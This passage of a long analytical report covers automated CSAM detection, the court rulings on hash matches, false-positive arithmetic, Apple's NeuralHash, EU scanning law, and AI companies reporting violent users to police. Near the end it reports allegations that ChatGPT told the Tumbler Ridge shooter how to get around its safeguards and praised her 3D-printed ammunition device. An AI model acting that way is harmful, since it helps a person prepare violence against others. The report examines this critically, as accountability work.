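| Court | Do police need a warrant for a hash-matched file nobody has opened? | What happened to the conviction |
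|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit (2018), Sixth Circuit (2020) | No | Upheld |
| Ninth Circuit (2021) | Yes | Thrown out |
| Second Circuit (2024) | Yes | Upheld, because police reasonably believed they needed no warrant |
| Fourth Circuit (2026) | Yes | Upheld, because the later evidence had too little connection with the search |
| Eleventh Circuit (2026) | No | Upheld, but with a new sentencing |
| D.C. Circuit (2026) | Undecided | Upheld, because police later relied on a magistrate's advice |

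The judges disagree mainly about what a hash match reveals. The Second Circuit said it reveals only that two strings of characters are the same. Google could not say how many children the picture showed or how old they were, because it had not opened this file and had apparently not kept the earlier picture. The court also reasoned that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a reviewer who once opened a stranger's file had not searched Maher's. The Eleventh Circuit answered that both files contained the same picture. It reasoned that the software calculates a hash from a file's contents, and that a reviewer had already viewed and classified those contents, so the hash was unlike the labels on the film boxes in *Walter*.

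The Eleventh Circuit's argument is stronger if the match is exact. But Google has told courts that its system identifies "exact or very similar" images. According to the D.C. Circuit, a matching video can be a slightly modified version or a file that mixes illegal footage with other material. An officer who opens such a file may well see something no reviewer has seen. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had allowed this without a warrant, but a Wisconsin ruling from January 2026 may come close. Wisconsin State Public Defender (2026) describes a video that nobody at Snapchat had opened and that NCMEC had matched to "visually similar files". The state's Supreme Court held that police needed no warrant to view it. The defendant asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, and the justices scheduled his petition for their conference on 28 September 2026.

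The evidence before the judges also differed. In the Eleventh Circuit's case, an investigator testified that files with the same hash are the same file, and nobody contradicted her. The Fourth Circuit had no evidence on how often Google's software matched different files, or on how often its reviewers had judged the original files correctly. The missing evidence about reviewers is more serious for innocent users, because the one-in-nine-quintillion figure is about two files sharing a hash, not about whether the reviewer judged the first file correctly.

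Requiring a warrant would not hinder the police much. The Second Circuit thought a hash match might well be enough for a judge to grant one, and the San Diego task force now gets a warrant whenever the company has not viewed the file. But because judges would usually approve a warrant based on the match, the requirement would not protect many innocent people. Its main benefit is that someone outside the police has to read how the company reached its conclusion.

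The Fourth Circuit's case also shows what can happen after a correct flag. Google reported 156 files, and its reviewers had opened 31 of them. An investigator in Bedford County, Virginia, traced the account to a house in Chesapeake and sent the report to the police there. A Chesapeake detective opened at least three of the files that Google's reviewers had not opened. She did so without a warrant, though she could lawfully have viewed any of the 31 without one. Police later searched the house, where a couple lived with children aged 8 and 13. They seized ten devices and found no CSAM on them. The offender was the couple's 21-year-old son, who had moved to another state.

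### Do users agree to all this?

Google warns users in its terms that it may review their files and report illegal material. Judge Raymond Randolph of the D.C. Circuit's panel would have decided the case on that basis alone. He thought that a user who had accepted those terms could not reasonably expect privacy for CSAM, and he compared Google's software to a dog that sniffs luggage for drugs.

The Fourth Circuit disagreed, holding that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in online files just as they do in a filing cabinet. A warning that Google may look at files does not give the police permission to do so. The terms in the Second Circuit's case were also unclear, because they said that Google might review content but then added "please don't assume that we do".

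The Ninth Circuit had told the Demarees that customers who give a shop pictures to print cannot expect the contents to stay private. That reasoning would be hard to apply to cloud storage, because a printer has to see a picture to do the job, while a company can store one without anybody looking at it. The law also seems to be moving towards protecting data that companies hold. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they acquired a man's location records from Google. Randolph thought that ruling irrelevant, because phones generate location data automatically while users choose to store CSAM. His distinction works less well for Mark than for a guilty user, because Mark's phone had uploaded a lawful picture automatically.

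### Illegal files, innocent users

Sometimes the software correctly flags CSAM, but the user did not know he had it. In 2025 Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded to his Google Drive a collection of images he was using to test a program that detects nudity. Academic papers had cited the collection and a file-sharing site for researchers distributed it, but Russo did not know it contained some CSAM. Google suspended his accounts. He reported the collection to a child-safety organisation, and the file-sharing site eventually removed it, but he could not get back into his accounts for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

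More accurate matching would not have helped Russo, since some of the files really were illegal. He differed from an offender in how he had obtained them. Google could have checked that fairly easily, because other researchers had the same collection and a child-safety organisation could confirm that he had reported it.

Meta's mistakes are harder to explain. In July 2025, BBC News reported on three Instagram users whom Meta had permanently banned for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored their accounts soon after the BBC raised their cases. More than 100 other people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them too. Some of those bans may have been correct, since guilty users can also contact journalists. But if a press inquiry was enough to reverse three permanent bans, Meta can't have reviewed the earlier appeals very thoroughly.

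### Appealing to Google and arguing at a counter

Google stood by both of its 2021 decisions after the police cleared the fathers. In a general statement to Gizmodo, it said that its team reviews each appeal and reinstates an account "if an error has been made". In October 2022, two months after the Times story, Jasper announced that Google would give more detailed reasons for suspensions and let users submit documents from independent professionals or the police.

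Giving reasons would have helped Mark, who had to guess what he was answering. Submitting documents might not have helped, because he had already sent Google a police report, which it rejected. Google needed a rule for how its reviewers should treat such a document. For example, the rule could be to restore an account once the police have closed the case, unless Google has evidence that the police did not see.

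Users still complain about the appeals. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology site, described a freelancer whose appeal Google rejected in ten minutes, although the company says reviews can take up to two days. The freelancer appealed again, asking for a human specialist, and had the account back within 24 hours. This is one user's report, and an experienced reviewer might reject a clear case in ten minutes. But the outcome suggests that the first review missed something, and an appeal should not depend on the user knowing to ask for a human specialist.

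A parent at a shop counter has some advantages. The clerk can ask what a picture shows, and the parent can produce a prescription, see whether the clerk has understood, and ask for the manager. If the shop still refuses, the parent can usually try another, and the family has lost at most a roll of film.

But being able to talk to a customer in person helps only if the staff ask before they call the police. In Georgia, two officers were waiting for the mother who went to collect the camping pictures. Asking first can also warn a guilty customer, so Google could not safely have written to Mark before reporting him. Once the police had closed the case, though, there was no investigation left to protect, and Google could have talked to him as openly as any shop manager.

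Google would probably reply that its rules can be stricter than the criminal law. Its support staff told Cassio that sending the pictures to his wife had broken the chat service's terms. EFF accepts that Google may choose its users, but objects that the company destroyed the fathers' email and photographs without warning. EFF would prefer encryption that prevents Google from seeing the files. That would have protected both fathers, but it would also have hidden pictures of the children the classifier is meant to find, those whose abusers used the same service.

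A smaller change would have prevented most of Mark's loss. Google could have closed the account but still given him a copy of his emails, contacts and undisputed photographs.

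## How often automated flags are wrong

Arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often automated flags are wrong, and police forces that have checked the reports they receive provide a better one. The two fathers' cases can't establish the rate.

### A billion pictures

Suppose a company scans a billion pictures, of which 1 in 100,000 is illegal. That makes 10,000 illegal pictures and 999,990,000 lawful ones. The company's classifier catches 95 per cent of the illegal pictures and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 9,500 illegal pictures, misses 500, and flags 999,990 lawful ones. Its precision, the share of flagged pictures that are illegal, is 9,500 out of 1,009,490, or just under 1 per cent.

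The invented photo lab reached 25 per cent with a less accurate technician, because 1 envelope in 200 was harmful.

The general rule is short. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of illegal pictures that the software catches, and *f* the share of lawful pictures that it wrongly flags. Then:

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so half the flags are right only if *f* is about equal to *bs*. In the example, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 105,000 lawful pictures, instead of the current 1 in 1,000.

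Advertised accuracy can mislead because precision depends on the mix of pictures as well as on the software. In 2022 the European Commission's impact assessment for a new scanning law quoted a precision of 99.9 per cent for a classifier made by Thorn, an American child-safety organisation. If a classifier reaches that precision on a test where half the pictures are illegal, it makes 999 right flags for every wrong one. If only 1 picture in 100,000 is illegal, the same classifier makes about 100 wrong flags for every right one.

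Human reviewers remove most of the wrong flags, but they need to be extremely accurate. Suppose they confirm all 9,500 illegal pictures and mistake only 1 per cent of the flagged lawful ones for abuse. They would still send the authorities about 10,000 wrong reports, more than half of the total. Checking each flagged picture for ten seconds would take about 2,800 hours.

The company could instead make the classifier stricter about what it flags. A setting that caught half the illegal pictures and wrongly flagged 1 lawful picture in 10 million would produce 5,000 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. But it would miss the other 5,000 illegal pictures, ten times as many as before.

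### Apple's thirty matches

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan with a different safeguard, which was to ignore an account until it had found about 30 illegal pictures there. Software called NeuralHash would use hash matching on the customer's phone to check each photograph against known CSAM before the phone uploaded it to iCloud, Apple's storage service. The fingerprints it used tolerated small edits.

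The phone would attach an encrypted packet to every upload, and the packet for each matching picture would contain one piece of a key. Each piece was like a point on a curve that takes 30 points to determine, just as a straight line takes two. Apple could open none of the packets until there were 30 matches, and then it could open all the matching ones. It would compare those pictures with the known images again using a second, independent fingerprint, and then a person would look at reduced copies, according to the security blog Educated Guesswork.

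Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion per year. With a billion accounts, that would mean fewer than one mistake every thousand years on average. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* quotes the company as saying that its threshold of 30 matches included "a drastic safety margin" and that it might change the threshold later but would still keep the promise.

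The promise was less extravagant than it sounds. Suppose NeuralHash wrongly matches one picture in a million and a customer has 100,000 pictures, which gives an average of 0.1 false matches. If the errors are independent, meaning that one false match makes another no more likely, the chance of wrongly flagging the account falls very fast as the threshold rises:

| Matches needed | Chance of wrongly flagging the account |
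|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 10 |
| 2 | About 1 in 200 |
| 3 | About 1 in 6,500 |
| 8 | About 1 in 4 trillion |

Eight matches would have been enough to keep the promise for this customer. With 30, the odds against a mistake are a number more than 60 digits long. But Apple would never have learned of a customer with 29 known images, or of one who photographed new abuse.

Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software, and others began looking for collisions, meaning different pictures with the same fingerprint. Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow found two accidental collisions among about 1.4 million ordinary pictures, one of them between a nail and a ski. This is fairly reassuring, because 1.4 million pictures make about a trillion pairs, and errors that rare are very unlikely to reach the threshold of 30 matches.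 The researcher Cory Cornelius made a patch of grey noise that matched a photograph of a dog. This is more worrying, because a malicious person might alter 30 harmless pictures to match illegal ones and send them to somebody. Apple had included the second fingerprint to catch such fakes.

### When the errors cluster

A threshold protects people only if the errors are independent. For example, a classifier might wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of lawful pictures, and a thousand users might have 2,000 such pictures each. With independent errors, each user would have about two false flags, and almost nobody would reach a threshold of 30.

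Now suppose that the classifier's 2,000 errors are all bath pictures, 40 from each of 50 parents. The error rate is still 0.1 per cent, but all 50 parents pass the threshold. Thirty flags are no stronger evidence than one, because the pictures all have the same innocent explanation. Similarly, the officials in Richardson added no evidence by looking at the same few prints one after another.

Apple's plan was less vulnerable to repeated false matches than a classifier would be, since NeuralHash searched only for copies of known images. But if a parent holds down the shutter and one of 40 near-identical frames happens to match a known image, the other 39 may match it too. A designer can keep those matches from adding up by counting near-identical pictures once.

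Pictures can also resemble each other in less obvious ways. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected in *ftpsi parameters* that nobody outside Apple knew what was in the 100.5 million photographs Apple had used for testing, of which only 500,000 were pornographic. It added that a general program for comparing images might not treat every kind of image the same way. This is a good objection, because a low average error rate on pets, receipts and landscapes is weak evidence about the error rate for an account full of photos of bare skin.

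Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Most critics worried less about false matches than about what else governments might make phones search for. A 2021 paper by cryptographers and security researchers concluded that scanning on phones amounts to mass interception spread across everyone's devices, according to the anoni.net community's *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to the European debate.

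Victims of abuse have since sued Apple for not scanning. In December 2024 a woman whose abuser had circulated pictures of her as a small child sued on behalf of up to 2,680 victims, who might together be due more than $1.2 billion. She alleges that Apple designed a way to find such pictures but didn't use it. West Virginia's attorney general filed a similar suit in February 2026. Apple says it is developing protections for children that do not weaken its customers' privacy. If such claims succeed, American companies will risk large damages for not scanning enough, but will still be immune from liability for excessive reporting.

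### What the police count as wrong

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error, as reports to Ireland's police show. NCMEC sent them 4,192 reports in 2020, according to figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained in 2022. The police confirmed 852 (20 per cent) as CSAM and classed 471 (11 per cent) as false positives, including pictures of children playing on a beach. The other 2,869 were in neither group.

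A privacy campaigner could correctly cite the 80 per cent of reports that the police failed to confirm, and a technology company the 11 per cent that were counted as mistaken. The share of innocent pictures was therefore at least 11 per cent, but these figures don't show how much higher it was. The police also kept information about people they had cleared, which the campaign group said was unlawful.

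Switzerland's federal police have said that about 80 per cent of reports have no criminal relevance. The German figures show that this is not an error rate, though privacy campaigners often quote it as one.

Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 tips from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353, or 52 per cent, were criminally relevant under German law, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), released by the interior ministry (BMI), the BKA and the government's commissioner on child abuse (UBSKM). In 2023, just under 50 per cent were relevant, based on 89,336 relevant tips in a Bundestag paper and a total of 180,287 in a BKA leaflet. The number of tips had nearly quadrupled since 2020.

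Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, describes the irrelevant half as false reports. Some surely are, but US law treats everyone under 18 as a child, and companies report on that basis. German law has separate rules for pictures of 14- to 17-year-olds and lets teenagers keep sexual pictures they made for their own use with the consent of everyone shown. A company can therefore identify such a picture correctly, report it as US law requires, and add to the German count of irrelevant tips.

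The report can still do harm. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, told Meister that these reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors, whom the system is supposed to protect. She is right, because strangers in two countries may look at a teenager's lawful picture. Better image recognition might help the parent of a child on a beach, but it would not solve this problem. Companies would need to apply the law of the user's country and know the ages of the people shown.

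Even a criminally relevant tip may not lead to a solved case. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that its officers had passed cases to the state authorities about 16,000 times from the 2024 tips, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. The other relevant tips were not necessarily mistakes, since several may concern the same person and others may lead to an internet address that the police can no longer trace. In September 2026, members of the far-right AfD asked the government in *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026) how many of the 106,353 relevant tips had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. Those figures are necessary to judge the system.

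The 2021 EU law that allowed scanning required companies to publish the number and share of their false positives, and governments to report what became of the cases. When the European Commission evaluated the scanning in 2023, it found that companies and governments had counted so differently that it could not tell from the data whether the scanning was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified the intrusion. It also saw no sign that the scanning was disproportionate. According to the anoni.net guide, Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital-rights group, says the Commission still has not clearly answered the question.

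*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), by Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford, looks at a different kind of failure. They interviewed 66 people at technology companies, police forces, NCMEC and elsewhere. Officers said two reports could look equally serious even though one would lead to a person who was abusing a child and the other to nothing. Companies often left out information about the user or the picture. Some reported viral images that people had shared as a joke or in outrage, without marking them as such. Estimates of the share of US reports that led to an arrest ranged from about 5 to 8 per cent.

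A report can correctly flag an illegal picture and still be useless because it doesn't identify anyone, so an arrest rate of 5 per cent does not mean that 95 per cent of reports were false. But useless reports do much the same damage as false ones when an officer has thousands to read, because both delay the officer in reaching children in danger.

### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon had a real case much like the invented one of a billion pictures. Before training its AI models on material from the public web, the company scanned billions of items for known CSAM. It removed 1,098,047 items and reported them all to the CyberTipline. People at Amazon later reviewed those items and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 99.6 per cent were false positives, and the company retracted 1,093,671 reports.

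Amazon's software had a precision of 0.4 per cent, less than half that of the invented classifier, although it probably flagged a smaller share of lawful items by mistake. Even if "billions" means only two billion, it wrongly flagged about 1 lawful item in 1,800, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the example. Its precision was lower because CSAM was rarer than in the example, with confirmed CSAM making up no more than about 1 item in 450,000.

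Amazon was also using hash matching, usually the more reliable method. Its spokesperson said the company had deliberately chosen "an over-inclusive threshold", so pictures that only loosely resembled a known image counted as matches. Pfefferkorn quotes that statement in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* and calls it astonishing that Amazon had been flooding the CyberTipline with reports it knew might be wrong.

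The loose threshold made sense for cleaning training data, because discarding a million lawful pictures out of billions hardly matters and leaving in a picture of abuse could do real harm. But Amazon was wrong to use the same threshold for reporting.

No family came under suspicion, because the pictures came from public websites, not customers' accounts. The errors instead burdened NCMEC and distorted public understanding. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, as calling Amazon "an outlier" that had supplied almost no information. According to Pfefferkorn, the reports contained neither the picture nor its fingerprint, so NCMEC could not have found the errors itself. It learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

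By then the reports had misled people for six months. The CyberTipline's form has one box for "Generative AI", and Amazon had ticked it because the pictures came from training data. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in half a year, under a headline about a flood of AI-generated abuse images. About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, and none of Amazon's involved an AI-generated picture. Pfefferkorn reasonably blames both organisations. Amazon could have explained its reports in two sentences, and NCMEC had known since early 2025 that companies used the box to mean different things.

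### The latest CyberTipline figures

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, containing 61.8 million files. The total still includes 1.1 million reports that Amazon later withdrew, about one in 20.

NCMEC also sorts reports into two kinds. A "referral" gives the police enough information to work with, usually a user's details, the pictures and a possible location. An "informational" report gives too little, or concerns an image that many people have already reported. NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports, which add up to more than the total, so it apparently counted some reports more than once. Neither label shows whether the user is innocent, because a report about a lawful picture can be detailed enough to be a referral, while one about a terrible crime can have so little detail that it is informational.

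NCMEC could not tell from more than 10 per cent of the companies' reports where the offence had happened. Repetition also inflates the totals. Of 29.4 million reported images, 13.9 million were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Those reports may all be correct, and each copy harms that child again, but they do not represent 1.4 million children for the police to find.

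The figures for AI need the same care. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025. Without Amazon's, the number is just over 400,000, which EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) compares with 4,700 in 2023. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks most of them down:

| How AI was involved, excluding Amazon's reports | Reports in 2025 |
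|---|---|
| Users altering CSAM with AI tools, without written prompts | More than 145,000 |
| Users uploading images and writing prompts to try to create CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users creating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | About 3,000 |
| Not enough information to tell | More than 133,000 |

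The problem is growing quickly even without Amazon's mistakes, but about a third of the remaining reports do not show what AI had to do with the case. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved markedly in early 2026. Amazon says it has changed its software to cut false positives.

NCMEC checks the fingerprints it gives to companies more carefully. Its analysts review each picture at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the shared list, which held more than 12.1 million fingerprints at the end of 2025. These reviews should keep nearly all innocent pictures off the list, but they can't prevent errors like Amazon's, which happened because the company matched new pictures to the list too loosely.

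### Europe's argument over voluntary scanning

European privacy law forbids companies to monitor private messages without their users' consent. In 2021 the EU made a temporary exception for companies that chose to look for CSAM. According to the campaigner Patrick Breyer, the European Parliament refused to extend the exception in March 2026, after rejecting the automated assessment of unknown private photos by a single vote (quoted in a later update to Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*). The exception expired on 3 April.

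The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in tips, but it still received more than 10,000 a month, slightly fewer than before, and told Meister that it could not link the dip to the change in the law. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced they would keep scanning, relying on other EU rules or their own terms of service. Meister concludes that Europe does not need the exception, but a few months of evidence can't support that conclusion, because large companies may tolerate legal doubt briefly while they expect a new law. A Commission official told national governments that the uncertainty already kept some companies from scanning throughout the EU.

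Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that governments adopted a new exception in July 2026. The exception, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, runs until 3 April 2028, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). As of early December 2026, companies in the EU may therefore scan unencrypted messages for CSAM but do not have to. The exception does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, such as those on WhatsApp and Signal, which only the sender and the recipient can read.

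The permanent law, which opponents call "chat control", is still under negotiation. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, which the anoni.net guide summarises, describes four positions on what companies should be free to look for:

| Who | Known images | New images | Grooming | Whose messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine governments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone's |
| Several other governments | Yes | Yes | No | Anyone's |
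| A further group of governments | Yes | No | No | Anyone's |
| Parliament | Yes | No | No | Specific users', with prior approval |

According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), Parliament wants a judge to give that approval. It would also accept compulsory detection orders against suspects.

Child-protection groups want companies to keep a permanent right to scan. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM, argues that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. Eurochild, a network of children's charities, has circulated a statement by a coalition that wants the permanent law to cover every form of online abuse, including grooming. Spain's government takes the same side, and its delegate said that a Spanish organisation had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

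Privacy advocates object to searching people whom nobody suspects. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, said that companies' voluntary participation does not make such mass surveillance lawful (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). His association would require concrete suspicion and a judge's order, and would limit searches to known material. Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, Breyer reported on 1 December (2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). When negotiators discussed combining voluntary scanning of everyone with wider detection orders, Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft called the idea "ridiculous" because it gave the governments what they wanted and more.

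The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the rules. But Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has now proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect them, according to a document leaked on 1 December. The Bar Association fears that companies could then check messages on the user's phone before encrypting them, much as Apple had planned to check photographs. The negotiators aim to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary exception still applies until 2028.

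Parliament's approach greatly improves precision. If 1 picture in 100 is illegal among users whom a judge has approved for scanning, the classifier in the example flags 9,500 illegal pictures and 990 lawful ones for every million it scans. Precision rises from under 1 per cent to 91 per cent with the same software. But a judge won't approve scanning for an abuser whom nobody suspects, and scanning everyone is one of the few ways to find such a person.

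Limiting scans of everyone to known images would be a reasonable compromise on accuracy if the law also covered how companies match them. Amazon searched only for known images and was wrong 249 times out of 250. Requiring a person to look at each match before the company reported it would have stopped nearly all of those reports, but an employee would have seen some private pictures that the software had wrongly matched.

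## When AI companies report users to the police

AI companies also report users who seem likely to hurt somebody. They have no list of known threats to match messages against, so reviewers have to use a person's messages to predict what that person will do. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff made such a judgement about a teenager in Canada and did not call the police. She killed eight people about eight months later.

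### The account OpenAI banned

Jesse Van Rootselaar lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. After she described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, OpenAI's automated system flagged her account for human review. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police.

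*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, relays a Wall Street Journal investigation reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. British Columbia's government goes further in a lawsuit, alleging that the review team recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's federal police, and that the leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The difference matters because leaders are expected to settle disagreements among reviewers but need a good reason to overrule a clear recommendation. OpenAI first said only that staff had considered a referral and decided that the conversations did not warrant one (CP24, 2026, *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy*). No court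 has tested any of these accounts.

OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The attack was still months away, so it probably wasn't imminent in the literal sense, which is a reason to distrust the test. Requiring imminent danger makes sense before police break down a door but much less sense before they visit a teenager, because a visit does the most good early, when there is time to ask about guns and talk to the family. Al DeGuzman, for example, had been preparing for two years when his pictures of pipe bombs alarmed a photo clerk in San Jose.

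The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed, and the company discovered it only after her name became public. A ban without a report alerts nobody who could help, just as a photo lab alerts nobody when it only refuses to print a picture of abuse.

On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

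In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it today. The company had made its criteria more flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon and a date in the same conversation. It had started that work with outside experts "several months ago", so the looser criteria may already have applied when the killings happened. The letter does not mention a review of users OpenAI had banned for violence under the old test. Such a review would have been a natural step after OpenAI decided that the test was too strict, and it might have led the company back to this account.

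OpenAI also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

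### What the families and the province allege

The mother of a 12-year-old girl whom Van Rootselaar shot three times sued OpenAI in March (The Canadian Press, *Tumbler Ridge MP backs mother's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). By September, victims' families had filed seven suits in federal court in California, and school staff and students were adding another 30 (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September.

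The families claim that OpenAI "could have, and should have, prevented" the shooting, as quoted in Global News' *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. The province claims in its suit that one telephone call to the RCMP could have done so. It is fair to say that a call could have prevented the shooting, but much harder to show that it would have. Officers might have found a weapon, or met a polite teenager who said she was writing a story. In October, American authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with the shooter to plan the attack. If that allegation is true, an investigation might have found more than her own conversations, depending on when the two began to talk.

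In its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits, OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern the police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools there, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). It also argued that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. The full text of the motion became public in early December, some weeks after OpenAI filed it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

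The families also accuse OpenAI of helping the attacker. Mother Jones magazine reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards and praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. OpenAI responds that the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her prompts and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

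Both sides may be right, because a model can refuse 1,800 requests and still answer others it should have refused. But the figure weakens OpenAI's case a little. A shop that had turned the same customer away 1,800 times would have wondered about her. When ChatGPT refuses a request, it ends only that exchange, and the company learns nothing from the refusals unless somebody adds them up. Some of her refused requests were probably harmless, and it is not clear how many came before the ban, but OpenAI could easily have kept a running total for each user.

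OpenAI wanted to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret, citing the police investigation, American law on electronic communications and British Columbia's privacy law. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge allowed narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. Privacy is a weak reason for hiding these conversations, since the user is dead and the dispute is about what the company knew.

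### A man in Florida

OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the police. In March 2026 he began telling ChatGPT about a break-up with his girlfriend of six months, and his messages soon turned to threats of rape, murder and suicide. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (IT之家, 2026), which relays a USA Today report, says he wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month. A South Korean report, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), adds that he described waiting for her in a gym's car park and claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun.

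OpenAI's system flagged the conversations, and the company reviewed them and told the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. An officer who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. Police went to check on the former girlfriend, who was 21. She said he was jealous and controlling and had kept contacting her from app-generated numbers. She had saved many of his messages, some of them threatening.

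Those messages turned a worrying conversation with a chatbot into a strong case, because they came from a different source and showed that he was already acting on his obsession. Police arrested him in May. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and a written threat to kill, and received eight years' probation, two of them with an electronic tag. Under the plea deal he avoided prison and a felony conviction.

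This is the best example so far of a useful report by an AI company, but it was slow. If he made his threat in March, as the Korean report says, the sheriff's office did not see his messages until April or later. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to OpenAI and how much to the FBI. The records also contained only his side of the conversation. Without the model's replies, a reader can't tell whether a user was answering a question, writing a story or receiving encouragement.

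What he wrote in the chats about the guns may also have been false, since his lawyer later said he owned none. A person can invent details for a chatbot and still be dangerous, so police should treat such messages as a reason to look for evidence, not as a confession.

### A joke and a diary

In August, Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over conversations that allegedly threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), reprinted from Al Jazeera, the man claimed to have an AR-15 rifle and suggested that he had Amodei "in his sights". He told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. He was not detained or charged.

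The report was still defensible, because a stranger who reads that a man has a rifle and a named target can't be expected to know he is joking, and the police could check with little disruption to him. But Anthropic's reviewers were judging a threat to their own boss. They had good reason to be cautious, and they might not have done the same for a threat to someone they had never heard of. A company could address this by having an outside reviewer apply the usual test to threats against its own staff.

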